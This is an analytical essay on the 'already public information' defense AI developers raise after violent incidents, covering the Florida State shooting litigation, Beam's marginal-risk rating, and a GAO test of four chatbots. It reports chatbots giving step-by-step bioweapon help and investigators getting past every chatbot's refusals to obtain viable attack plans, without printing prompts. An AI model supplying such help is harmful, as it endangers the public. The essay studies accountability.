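OpenAI's periodic reports on accounts it has banned for misuse also include statements that sound much more like the defense. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes suspected China-based hackers who used ChatGPT to research software vulnerabilities and debug code, while also sending malicious emails to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI concluded that the model did not appear to give them "novel capabilities or directions" that they could not have obtained from multiple public resources, and said this was in line with its first threat report.

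The sentence is only about novelty, so it leaves open whether the hackers worked faster or made fewer mistakes. Some of them asked for help with code they had provided, and no published source would have listed its errors.

OpenAI can truthfully make this statement and also treat a model as High in biology. The statement describes what apparently skilled computer hackers got from OpenAI's 2024 models with safeguards on. The High threshold is about what a model could do for a biology novice, who may benefit from information an expert already has, and OpenAI tests for it partly with versions of the model that do not refuse.

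After a biological attack, OpenAI would need to show that this attacker, with his background, could have obtained the same help elsewhere. It could not simply reuse the sentence, because the finding about SweetSpecter is no evidence that he could.

### How a senator would read them together

At a hearing a month after an attack, a senator could read out the definition of "High" and ask the company's chief executive whether the company had applied it to the model the attacker used. The chief executive would answer that it had, as a precaution. The senator could then read out the spokesman's statement that everything in the chat logs was already online, and ask which of the two statements the company believed when it released the product.

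Developers correctly reply that a precautionary classification is not a finding of uplift. OpenAI said so before anyone had a reason to blame it. It explains in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also says that high scores on some tests do not establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

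The rating in the system card is strong evidence that the company foresaw that its model might help an attacker, but weak evidence that the model helped this one. To prove that the chatbot caused the attack, a prosecutor would need the chat logs, the laboratory notes and an expert on what the attacker could have managed alone. The prosecutor could start with the system card if the charge were that the company ignored a known danger. The card would also list the safeguards that the company said it had in place, which the prosecutor could compare with what happened.

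If a company loses a case because its card gave a model a cautious rating, the next company will rate its models less cautiously or publish less about them. Legislators who want honest warnings therefore have a reason to protect the companies that give them, at least on the question of causation. But the explanation that a rating is only precautionary becomes less convincing as it is repeated. "We cannot rule it out" was a natural thing to say about a new model in July 2025. Fifteen months later OpenAI was still applying the High classification, and by then it had test results above its own marks.

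### The Wall Street Journal's account

The senator would also have evidence from after the first High rating. The Wall Street Journal's 2026 investigation, which Digi24 summarised for Romanian readers, found that after an update in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about making or using biological weapons and poisons. The models gave some of them step-by-step instructions. In early 2026 some users asked how to spread infectious agents, and one was interested in a measles outbreak that a vaccine would not stop.

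OpenAI did not report the users whose accounts it blocked, and no American law required it to. A spokeswoman said the company had built a system in 2025 to identify people who might be trying to develop biological weapons, and that finding them among about 2.5 billion requests a day was difficult.

OpenAI had activated its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent that July and announced the same for GPT-5. Digi24's summary does not identify the model behind each answer, so some may have come from a product without those safeguards. If none did, the safeguards let through the kind of help they were meant to stop.

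The bans create a different problem for the defense. Critics would ask why OpenAI closed users' accounts if the answers they read were no worse than a library book. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it banned people for what they seemed to want, just as a librarian might ask a man to leave for saying that he wanted to poison his wife, whatever books the library held. But that reply makes the defense much less useful. The dispute would then be about what OpenAI knew about those users and whether a ban was enough, and it would matter little whether the information was online.

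The account does not show that ChatGPT helped anyone carry out an attack, or what these users could have found on their own.

### Beam and the moving baseline

Other developers have chosen a baseline that changes over time. Reflection, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a marginal-risk framework. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

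The rating gives little information about what Beam can do. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared, but four others scored at least 60%. Expert biologists had a median below 31% on questions matched to their specialties, and all 13 models beat them. Any of these models might look alarming compared with the tools of 2021, but none looks unusual within this group.

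Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4.

Beam appears far safer than Kimi on average almost entirely because one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of his group's total. Without him, the Kimi average falls to roughly 1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The Reflection Team acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant and conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

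The trial does not fully support even that conclusion. Nobody worked with a search engine alone, so there was no comparison group for measuring uplift. The zeros do limit the possible uplift, because a person who scores zero with a model cannot have gained anything on that scale. The participant who scored 56 might have done as well without Kimi, or might have scored zero. One high score in ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The median score is also a poor measure of the danger, since an attack needs only one person for whom the model works.

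A sensible argument supports Reflection's approach. If Kimi K3 is already publicly downloadable, withholding Beam would not stop an attacker from using Kimi. Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in one test, the second-highest rate among the models tested, so an attacker who switched from Kimi to Beam might get less help. Considered on its own, the release could be harmless or even slightly beneficial.

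The problem arises when developers repeat that decision. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1% chance of success, and each new model makes success 10% more likely than the previous model did. Every developer tests against the previous release, finds an increase too small to matter, and truthfully reports no material change. The table applies the probability-of-causation formula to these invented figures, using first the previous release and then the 2021 tools as the baseline.

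| Release | Chance of success | Against the previous release | Against 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 9% | 9% |
| Second | 1.21% | 9% | 17% |
| Fourth | 1.46% | 9% | 32% |
| Eighth | 2.14% | 9% | 53% |

If each release makes a successful attack a tenth more likely than the release before it did, an attack that succeeds after the eighth release more likely than not needed AI. Yet each of the eight developers can say there is only a 9% chance that its own improvement made the difference. Small trials make that claim easier to make, because with ten people in each group, a developer would have almost no chance of detecting an increase of a tenth, or even a doubling from 1% to 2%.

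Total risk would not rise in this way if each new model were no more useful than the best existing one. It could still rise in other ways, since a cheaper or easier model may reach people who would not have used the earlier ones. The moving baseline also favors companies that release a dangerous capability after another company has done so, because they can point to an earlier model and the first company could not.

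Developers could report how a new model compares with both 2021 tools and the best model already available. The first comparison would show how much AI as a whole had raised the risk, and the second would show how much the latest release had added. Reflection made only the second comparison in its trial.

OpenAI rates its models against a fixed baseline, but it can change the safeguards it requires. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI's conditions are that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that its safeguards must stay more protective. If a rival's model has already raised the overall risk, the first condition becomes easier to meet. OpenAI could then weaken its protections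 on a model it still rated High and say that the extra danger already existed.

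## The Florida State University shooting and OpenAI's public-sources statement

The fullest public test of the already-online defense so far involves a shooting rather than a biological attack. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him facts widely available on the internet.

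OpenAI had said nearly the same thing before. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to police, he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. Liz Bourgeois, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities, according to the AI Incident Database. A commentary in Fortune accepted that the information was available elsewhere, but objected that ChatGPT makes it easier to get. At the time, outsiders knew some of Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's answers, so they could not check OpenAI's account.

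### The shooting and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025, shortly before lunch, a gunman killed two people and wounded six near the university's student union in Tallahassee. Officers shot and wounded the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect in deadly campus* (2026).

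According to chat logs described by Legal Newsline, Ikner asked ChatGPT on the day of the shooting what happens to mass shooters, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it takes to attract national news coverage. He also asked about ammunition, and ChatGPT corrected a mistake he made about it. PBS reported that the widow of one victim alleges he asked when the student union was busiest.

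None of this information required expertise to find. Newspapers have covered past shootings, any gun shop could explain the ammunition, and a student could learn when the union was busy by walking past it. Ikner allegedly took the guns from his parents' home. Some of the ammunition questions concerned a shotgun, while PBS describes the gunman firing a handgun, so those answers may have had no effect on the deaths. The attack could easily have happened in much the same way without ChatGPT, although nobody has established that it would have. An answer about news coverage might also have strengthened his resolve, which is much harder to test than whether he could have found the information elsewhere.

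The questions look more alarming together than they do separately. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2026) argued that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. The College Fix also reports her argument that Ikner asked hundreds of questions that did not in themselves reveal a plan. According to News From The States, the widow's lawyers call ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator" and say that it failed to connect the dots.

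The two sides disagree about whether to judge each answer or the whole conversation. The already-online defense judges each answer separately. A web page about the student union is the same even if the reader has just asked about mass shooters, whereas a chatbot uses earlier messages to produce its next answer. Search companies can also keep a user's history, which makes this contrast less useful to the widow's lawyers. But few people would expect a search engine to respond to a worrying series of questions as a person would, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT as something people can talk to.

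### OpenAI's statement and the attorney general's answer

OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters told Fox that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She said it had given factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. She described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day. She said that after learning of the shooting, OpenAI had identified an account it believed was Ikner's and shared the information with the police.

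When the widow sued in May, another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, repeated the sentence about public sources word for word, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*.

OpenAI said that the information was publicly available and that ChatGPT was not responsible. It did not say that Ikner would have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, a claim that would connect the two statements. That claim is unusually plausible here, but a spokeswoman who made it would be guessing at a suspect's state of mind and would sound callous to the families. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had encouraged him, which would be unnecessary if public availability were enough to clear ChatGPT of responsibility.

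James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". He did not argue about what was online. The Straits Times' *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI and ChatGPT over deadly shooting* quotes him as saying that the chatbot had advised the gunman on the type of gun, the ammunition and whether a gun would be useful at short range.

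Uthmeier's comparison answers the point about public sources well. Someone who knows that a friend is planning a massacre and tells him when the building will be full cannot excuse himself by showing that the opening hours were on the university's website. But the comparison assumes that the adviser knew about the plan. A gun-shop clerk who answers a stranger's question about ammunition, with no sign of what the stranger intends, has not committed murder, because criminal law generally requires an accomplice to intend to help. Uthmeier's hypothetical adviser has read every message, whereas OpenAI's account of finding the user after the shooting suggests that none of its employees had.

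People suing OpenAI have still found the comparison useful. Two complaints from July 2026, Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) and Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), open with it.

### The criminal investigation and the gunman's trial

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and made it a criminal one on 21 April. Under Florida law, prosecutors can charge a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if he had committed it. Uthmeier said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have done more".

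State prosecutors subpoenaed what they thought important: OpenAI's internal policies, its training materials, and records of how it handles threats of violence and cooperates with the police. These documents could show what the company expected and how it prepared, but they would reveal little about what Ikner could have found with a search engine.

A criminal case against OpenAI would be difficult. Professor Banzhaf, a legal scholar interviewed by The College Fix, notes that guilt beyond a reasonable doubt is much harder to prove than a civil claim. But he expects free-speech defenses to fail, and he points to an earlier suit against the publisher of a book that a killer had used for advice. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in June that the criminal investigation was ongoing, and OpenAI does not appear to have been charged by late November.

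The court moved Ikner's trial from October 2026 to 8 June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In May, his lawyer told the court that the chatbot conversations and the investigation of OpenAI had complicated the case (WUWF, 2026, *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person*). Judge Lance Neff disagreed and said that Ikner was entitled to a fair trial rather than a perfect one.

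The local state attorney's prosecution of Ikner could conflict with another office's investigation of OpenAI. Ikner's lawyers may cite ChatGPT's influence to argue against a death sentence, and the more forcefully the Florida prosecutors investigating OpenAI blame the chatbot, the easier that argument will be to make. The two offices may therefore prefer different accounts of what ChatGPT did.

### The state's lawsuit, bill and request for an injunction

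On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The Florida Attorney General's Office named five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman in its *Complaint* (2026). PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and reports that the state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Miami Herald reports that the state uses Ikner's questions as one example of a general failure to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous help.

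The state's outside law firm, Keller Postman (2026), also answers the public-sources statement by contrasting ChatGPT, which actively generates its answers, with "static content available elsewhere on the internet". This distinction is real, but it matters little in the Florida State case, where several of the answers were short facts that a web page could have supplied just as well. It would matter more if one person had used a chatbot for weeks to diagnose their failed experiments.

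Some of the state's claims do not depend on what was already online. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while failing to warn of its dangers, and OpenAI cannot defend that marketing by showing that the same information was available elsewhere. The state could win on deception without proving that ChatGPT changed anything about the shooting, but it would have to prove that OpenAI's statements misled people.

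The suit was in federal court for part of the summer. In September, a federal judge sent it back to state court, ruling that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the consumer-protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the company, which would all depend on the chatbot's part in a crime.

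Three weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and restrict children's access to ChatGPT. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that he relied on OpenAI's recent security disclosures, including one about the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, and on Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

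By then the dispute had moved from what ChatGPT told Ikner to AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had already suspended training of its most advanced models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT rischia lo stop*, which gives the statement in Italian. He said OpenAI would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. He did not mention public sources, which would not have answered the complaint about AI agents.

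A late-October Wall Street Journal overview, which Hindustan Times ran as *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, describes the request for an injunction but mentions no ruling on it.

### What OpenAI argues in court

Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people who died, filed the first private suit. Her *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026, names both Ikner and OpenAI as defendants and includes claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Mall and Askins followed in July. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

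Joshi's lawyers have tried to answer the public-sources argument in advance. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that they describe ChatGPT as a product that reasons, analyses and communicates directly with its users, rather than a "passive repository for information". CyberScoop reports that they also allege ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm".

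OpenAI's reported arguments in court differ from its press statement. In September it asked the court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has evidently made a free speech argument too, since Joshi told the court in October that OpenAI could not hide behind the First Amendment (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

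A week later, OpenAI made an argument in court that was closer to its press statement. It asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Information can be factual without being public. A court could accept that nobody should be liable for stating facts without asking whether those facts were online, and that argument would cover even a fact that only ChatGPT supplied. Public availability may still help OpenAI make the argument, because a judge will be reluctant to punish a company for telling someone what he could have read in any encyclopedia. But none of the grounds in these reports depends on availability.

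Procedure probably explains much of the change. When a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. What Ikner could have found without ChatGPT is a question of fact, so arguing about it is of limited use at this stage. Whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty is largely a question of law, and a ruling for OpenAI could end the case without a trial. If the suits survive, OpenAI could return to the availability argument when the families have to prove causation, and could call an expert to show how quickly a search engine produces the same answers.

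Even then, availability would help OpenAI against only some of the claims. The families can complain that ChatGPT gave the answers or that OpenAI failed to alert anyone, and each complaint needs a different comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 96% chance of going ahead if the chatbot answers, 95% if it refuses, and 40% if the company also calls the police in time. The probability-of-causation formula then gives only a 1% chance that a completed attack needed the answers, but a 58% chance that a call would have prevented it. OpenAI would have a nearly perfect defense to the first complaint and a poor one to the second.

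This may be why OpenAI has concentrated on knowledge and duty. The facts could also help it on those issues. If the revealing questions came only on the day of the shooting, OpenAI may have had only a few hours to notice them, identify the user and get the police to act.

OpenAI had already faced criticism over a user it had flagged. Engadget recounts a Wall Street Journal report that in 2025 the company flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not report the threats to the police. Canadian regulators called for changes, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement. The criticism was about the failure to report the threats, so it would have been just as serious if ChatGPT had refused to answer any of the user's questions.

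The Florida suits remain undecided. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that on 25 November OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits, arguing that established law does not recognize the claims.

### How badly the defense failed

The statement about public sources did not protect OpenAI. Within six months of opening the criminal investigation, Uthmeier had sued the company, proposed a new criminal law and asked a judge to halt its work on new models. He did this even though the claim that ChatGPT made little difference is about as strong in this case as it is ever likely to be.

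The defense does persuade some people. Brown, for example, looked at the chat exchange and agreed with OpenAI. The company's April statement responded to an investigation that Uthmeier had already announced, so it could only have discouraged his later steps. Florida was also eager to confront technology companies. In a single week of October, according to the Wall Street Journal's overview, the state asked a judge to restrict children's access to Meta's platforms, won a ruling in favor of its social-media ban for minors, and sued Discord. An attorney general with less interest in the subject might have read the same chat logs and left OpenAI alone.

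Florida's campaign also shows that a developer using this defense cannot rely on party loyalty, because even the most pro-business politicians may turn against it after a killing in their own state. Uthmeier and Governor Ron DeSantis are Republicans, and they have pursued AI companies even though President Trump's administration wants light regulation.

No court in these cases has accepted or rejected, in a reported ruling, the argument that the information was already public. A judge could dismiss all of the private suits on other grounds without deciding that question.

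### What would differ after a biological attack

OpenAI would find it harder to claim that its model made no difference after a biological attack. Almost anyone can understand an answer about ammunition or the busiest hour at a student union, but a novice may need help to use a virology paper.

After a biological attack, the developer's own publications would also count against it. Uthmeier could quote OpenAI's High classification for biology, whereas he had no such rating to quote about the shooting because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for help with shootings.

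"We could not have known" might also be a weaker argument after a biological attack. Hunters, novelists and worried students all ask about guns and shootings, and very few of them are planning a shooting. Fewer people ask for help producing a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI says it already has a system to look for them. Producing a pathogen also takes longer, so an attacker might consult a chatbot for months, giving the company many more chances to notice him than it had on the day of the Florida shooting. But if he posed as a vaccine researcher and asked the questions a real one would ask, the company would have a much better excuse for missing him.

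Some differences would favor the developer. A biological attempt can fail at many points, and if it fails before anyone is hurt, there may be no bereaved family to bring a lawsuit and no injury for a court to trace to the model. Federal investigators would also probably take the lead, and they answer to an administration that has been much friendlier to AI companies than Florida has. An attack that killed hundreds of people would make that stance much harder to maintain.

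## The 2026 GAO test and how investigators would trace a model's contribution

While OpenAI was fighting the Florida suits, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help someone plan an attack. It released the results on 18 November 2026. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". After an attack, a developer could cite the finding that the information wasn't new, while a critic could point to the time saved.

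### What GAO did

GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026, without telling the developers. They chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using survey and web-traffic data, as MeriTalk (2026) reports, and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. The scenarios, neither of which involved biology, were a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

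All four chatbots blocked some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time and had usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO's investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosive would detonate. GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

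The plans also contained mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and other responses had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations" (invented facts). That is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, because only two of the four plans gave an exact date, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) attributes both dates to the bomb plans.

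GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded, and it did not try out every instruction. It ran only one test per chatbot, so it could not compare the companies. The test shows that in spring 2026 a capable and persistent person could get planning help from all four products. It is weak evidence about biology, where someone with a good plan still has months of laboratory work to do.

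### The missing comparison

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that GAO had no baseline without a model and therefore no measure of uplift. Anthropic also questioned whether the test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

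GAO's answer weakens its summary. GAO timed only the chatbots. If it did not measure a speed advantage, "weeks or months" is an estimate of how long the work would take without a chatbot, though that estimate may well be right.

A fair comparison would have needed two groups of investigators working on the same scenario, one with chatbots and the other with only a search engine. Experts would then have judged the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The comparison would also have needed many more people, like the Amazon study of written plans.

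If the speed advantage is real, it matters even when every fact was already public. Suppose, with invented figures, that each week of planning carries a 2% chance that a relative, a shopkeeper or the police will notice something. The chance of discovery is then about 18% over ten weeks of planning and about 0.3% over a single day. A chatbot that cut the planning from ten weeks to a day would make an attack more likely to go ahead without supplying any new information. It might also help an attacker who would otherwise have lost interest within weeks to keep going. The gain would be smaller in a biological attack, because the laboratory work would still give people plenty of time to notice the attacker.

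Anthropic was right about the method but did not use that to dismiss the test. In its letter, it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said "we take the finding seriously", according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, asked for enough detail to "reproduce the results", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

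GAO withheld its prompts and concealed which chatbot produced which plan, so that nobody could use the report to repeat the tests. This secrecy is sensible, but it also means that if someone uses Claude in a real attack next year, neither Anthropic nor its critics will be able to tell from the published report what Claude did in GAO's tests.

### Which details came from ChatGPT

OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from details that came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. The complaint has some basis, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. This reply establishes that ChatGPT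 gave dangerous help, but not how much of the plan came from it.

This dispute suggests that the same question would be hard to settle after a real attack. OpenAI disputed GAO's account even though the investigators had typed every request themselves and could say honestly what they had known beforehand. After a real attack, the suspect who could provide that information may be dead, silent or lying.

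OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of these results. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said that three of the responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused the requests behind them.

Three of the 325 prompts succeeded, which is less than 1%, but even a low success rate can still give an attacker harmful information. Walsh, describing his discussions with a company he did not name, said that about a third of more than 300 prompts got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and the rest got redirections to something less harmful. He was unimpressed, because "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

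The replay also tested a different product. GAO had used the consumer models of that spring, which for OpenAI meant the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security News Wire. All four companies said their products had improved since. An OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News, in a comment that appears in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). The improvements may be real and would be worth knowing about in a future attack, but victims of a past attack would want to know about the version the attacker had used.

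Part of OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with what it said in Florida. OpenAI cited its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and wrote that the models should refuse to help when the context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". By that standard, an answer can be a failure even if every fact in it is publicly available.

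### How Senator Hassan used the findings

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, requested the investigation. She is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and she promised that one of her first hearings as chair would be on AI.

"The AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical," she said when GAO released the report. FedScoop reports that she also warned that a chatbot could give a terrorist "a concrete playbook" for killing people in under half a day. GAO did not go that far. Professional investigators spent the 12 hours putting the plans together, partly from other sources, and GAO cautioned that the success of a real attack would depend on factors other than the information the chatbots supplied. In her reported remarks, she does not address Anthropic's question about internet search.

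Senator Hassan may not need to address the argument that the information was already online. According to IBTimes UK, she called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates and the reporting of illegal activity to the police. FedScoop reports that she is also looking into more rigorous safety testing. Whether a chatbot is more helpful than a search engine makes little difference to a duty to report a user who announces a murder. Her office says that, before the test, she helped introduce a bill on extreme risks from foreign adversaries' use of AI, including biological attacks.

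Walsh told Cybernews that he feared someone would do something terrible with AI's help, and said of the report that "at that point this work will again come to the fore". But the test covered bomb and grid plans, so it would be little help in deciding what a model contributed to a biological attack. Investigators would need evidence from the case itself.

### What chat logs can prove

A hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its developer's servers, so the developer normally has the fullest record of the conversation. GAO reported in an October 2024 assessment that commercial developers say they monitor how people use their models after release. The developer could therefore be a defendant as well as the main holder of the evidence.

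A complete log shows investigators the order of events, including what the suspect asked, what the model answered, whether he came back to report a failure, and whether the company's monitoring flagged him. But it doesn't show whether he understood the answer or acted on it. He may also have known the answer already, since people often ask questions to check what they think they know.

Chat logs tend to be better evidence of what a suspect intended than of what the model added. South Korean police accuse a woman of killing two men with sedatives and alcohol after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that her questions were factual and would not raise alarms, and the police do not allege that ChatGPT gave anything but factual answers. A lawyer for one victim's family, quoted in Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders*, said the woman's intent to kill would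 be difficult to prove without the conversations. Her defense says the deaths were accidental.

The Korean case also offers a hint about whether the chatbot contributed. Police allege that an earlier victim survived a drugged drink, and Jezebel describes the woman discussing doses with the chatbot before the two men died. After a biological attack, investigators would look for the same sequence of a failed attempt, a question to a model and a successful attempt. But that sequence would not prove that the model's answers mattered, because someone whose first attempt failed might have changed the dose without asking anyone.

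The chat history on a suspect's phone may be incomplete. In GAO's test, two of the companies removed parts of the chat histories after GAO's investigators had received some answers, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Investigators of an attack would have to ask the company for the original history, if it had kept one, along with any warnings its monitoring produced and the exact version of the model.

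### A Brazilian arrest and half a conversation

A developer can determine what police learn by choosing what to hand over. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026, BBC News Brasil) describes a 36-year-old man who talked to ChatGPT for about two months. Police in the state of Espírito Santo say his messages indicated a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself.

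OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the ministry told the state police, according to Exame's *Como a OpenAI decide quando avisar a polícia sobre conversas no ChatGPT* (2026). Officers arrested the man on 19 June 2026, one day before the date he had allegedly chosen.

The case matters because investigators say the poisons he researched included ricin, a toxin from castor beans, but it is thin evidence of a biological attempt. A BBC report that appeared in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı* says officers found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances, and were still waiting for laboratory results in August. Exame's account mentions cyanide but not ricin. The man left custody on 13 August, after 54 days, because the investigation had taken too long. He faced no charge at that point and denied wanting to harm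 his son. His lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot.

His messages still gave the police an intended victim, a date and several things to look for in his house. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said that officers had confirmed everything OpenAI passed on, but that the company had sent only the man's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. The police therefore knew what he claimed to want but had no direct evidence of what ChatGPT had given him. If he had gone on to make a toxin, neither the police nor OpenAI could have used that file to show whether the model had helped him.

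Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court needs the whole conversation to judge whether the chatbot was merely reacting to the man or shaping the discussion. OpenAI declined to explain why it had left out the chatbot's replies. It may have wanted to disclose no more than the emergency required, or to avoid sending dangerous answers through several agencies. But the replies are also the part that could embarrass the company. In a Florida stalking case, a deputy also reviewed logs that contained the suspect's messages but not ChatGPT's responses, according to a Palm Beach Post report that The Daily Wire quotes.

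OpenAI was in a much more comfortable position in Brazil than in the Florida State case, where it identified the suspect's account only after two people had died. In Brazil it was the source of the warning, with no deaths to answer for and no need to argue that information about poisons was already online. It told Exame that it may notify the authorities when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. No Brazilian law required it to warn anyone, so it could take credit for choosing to.

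The alert that earned OpenAI credit also showed that automated screening followed by human review can identify a dangerous user from his accumulated messages, so "we could not have known" will be less convincing next time. A lawyer could also ask when in those two months the first warning appeared. If the police had arrived two days later, the alert would have proved that OpenAI took the man seriously, and his son's family could have asked why ChatGPT was still answering him, if it was.

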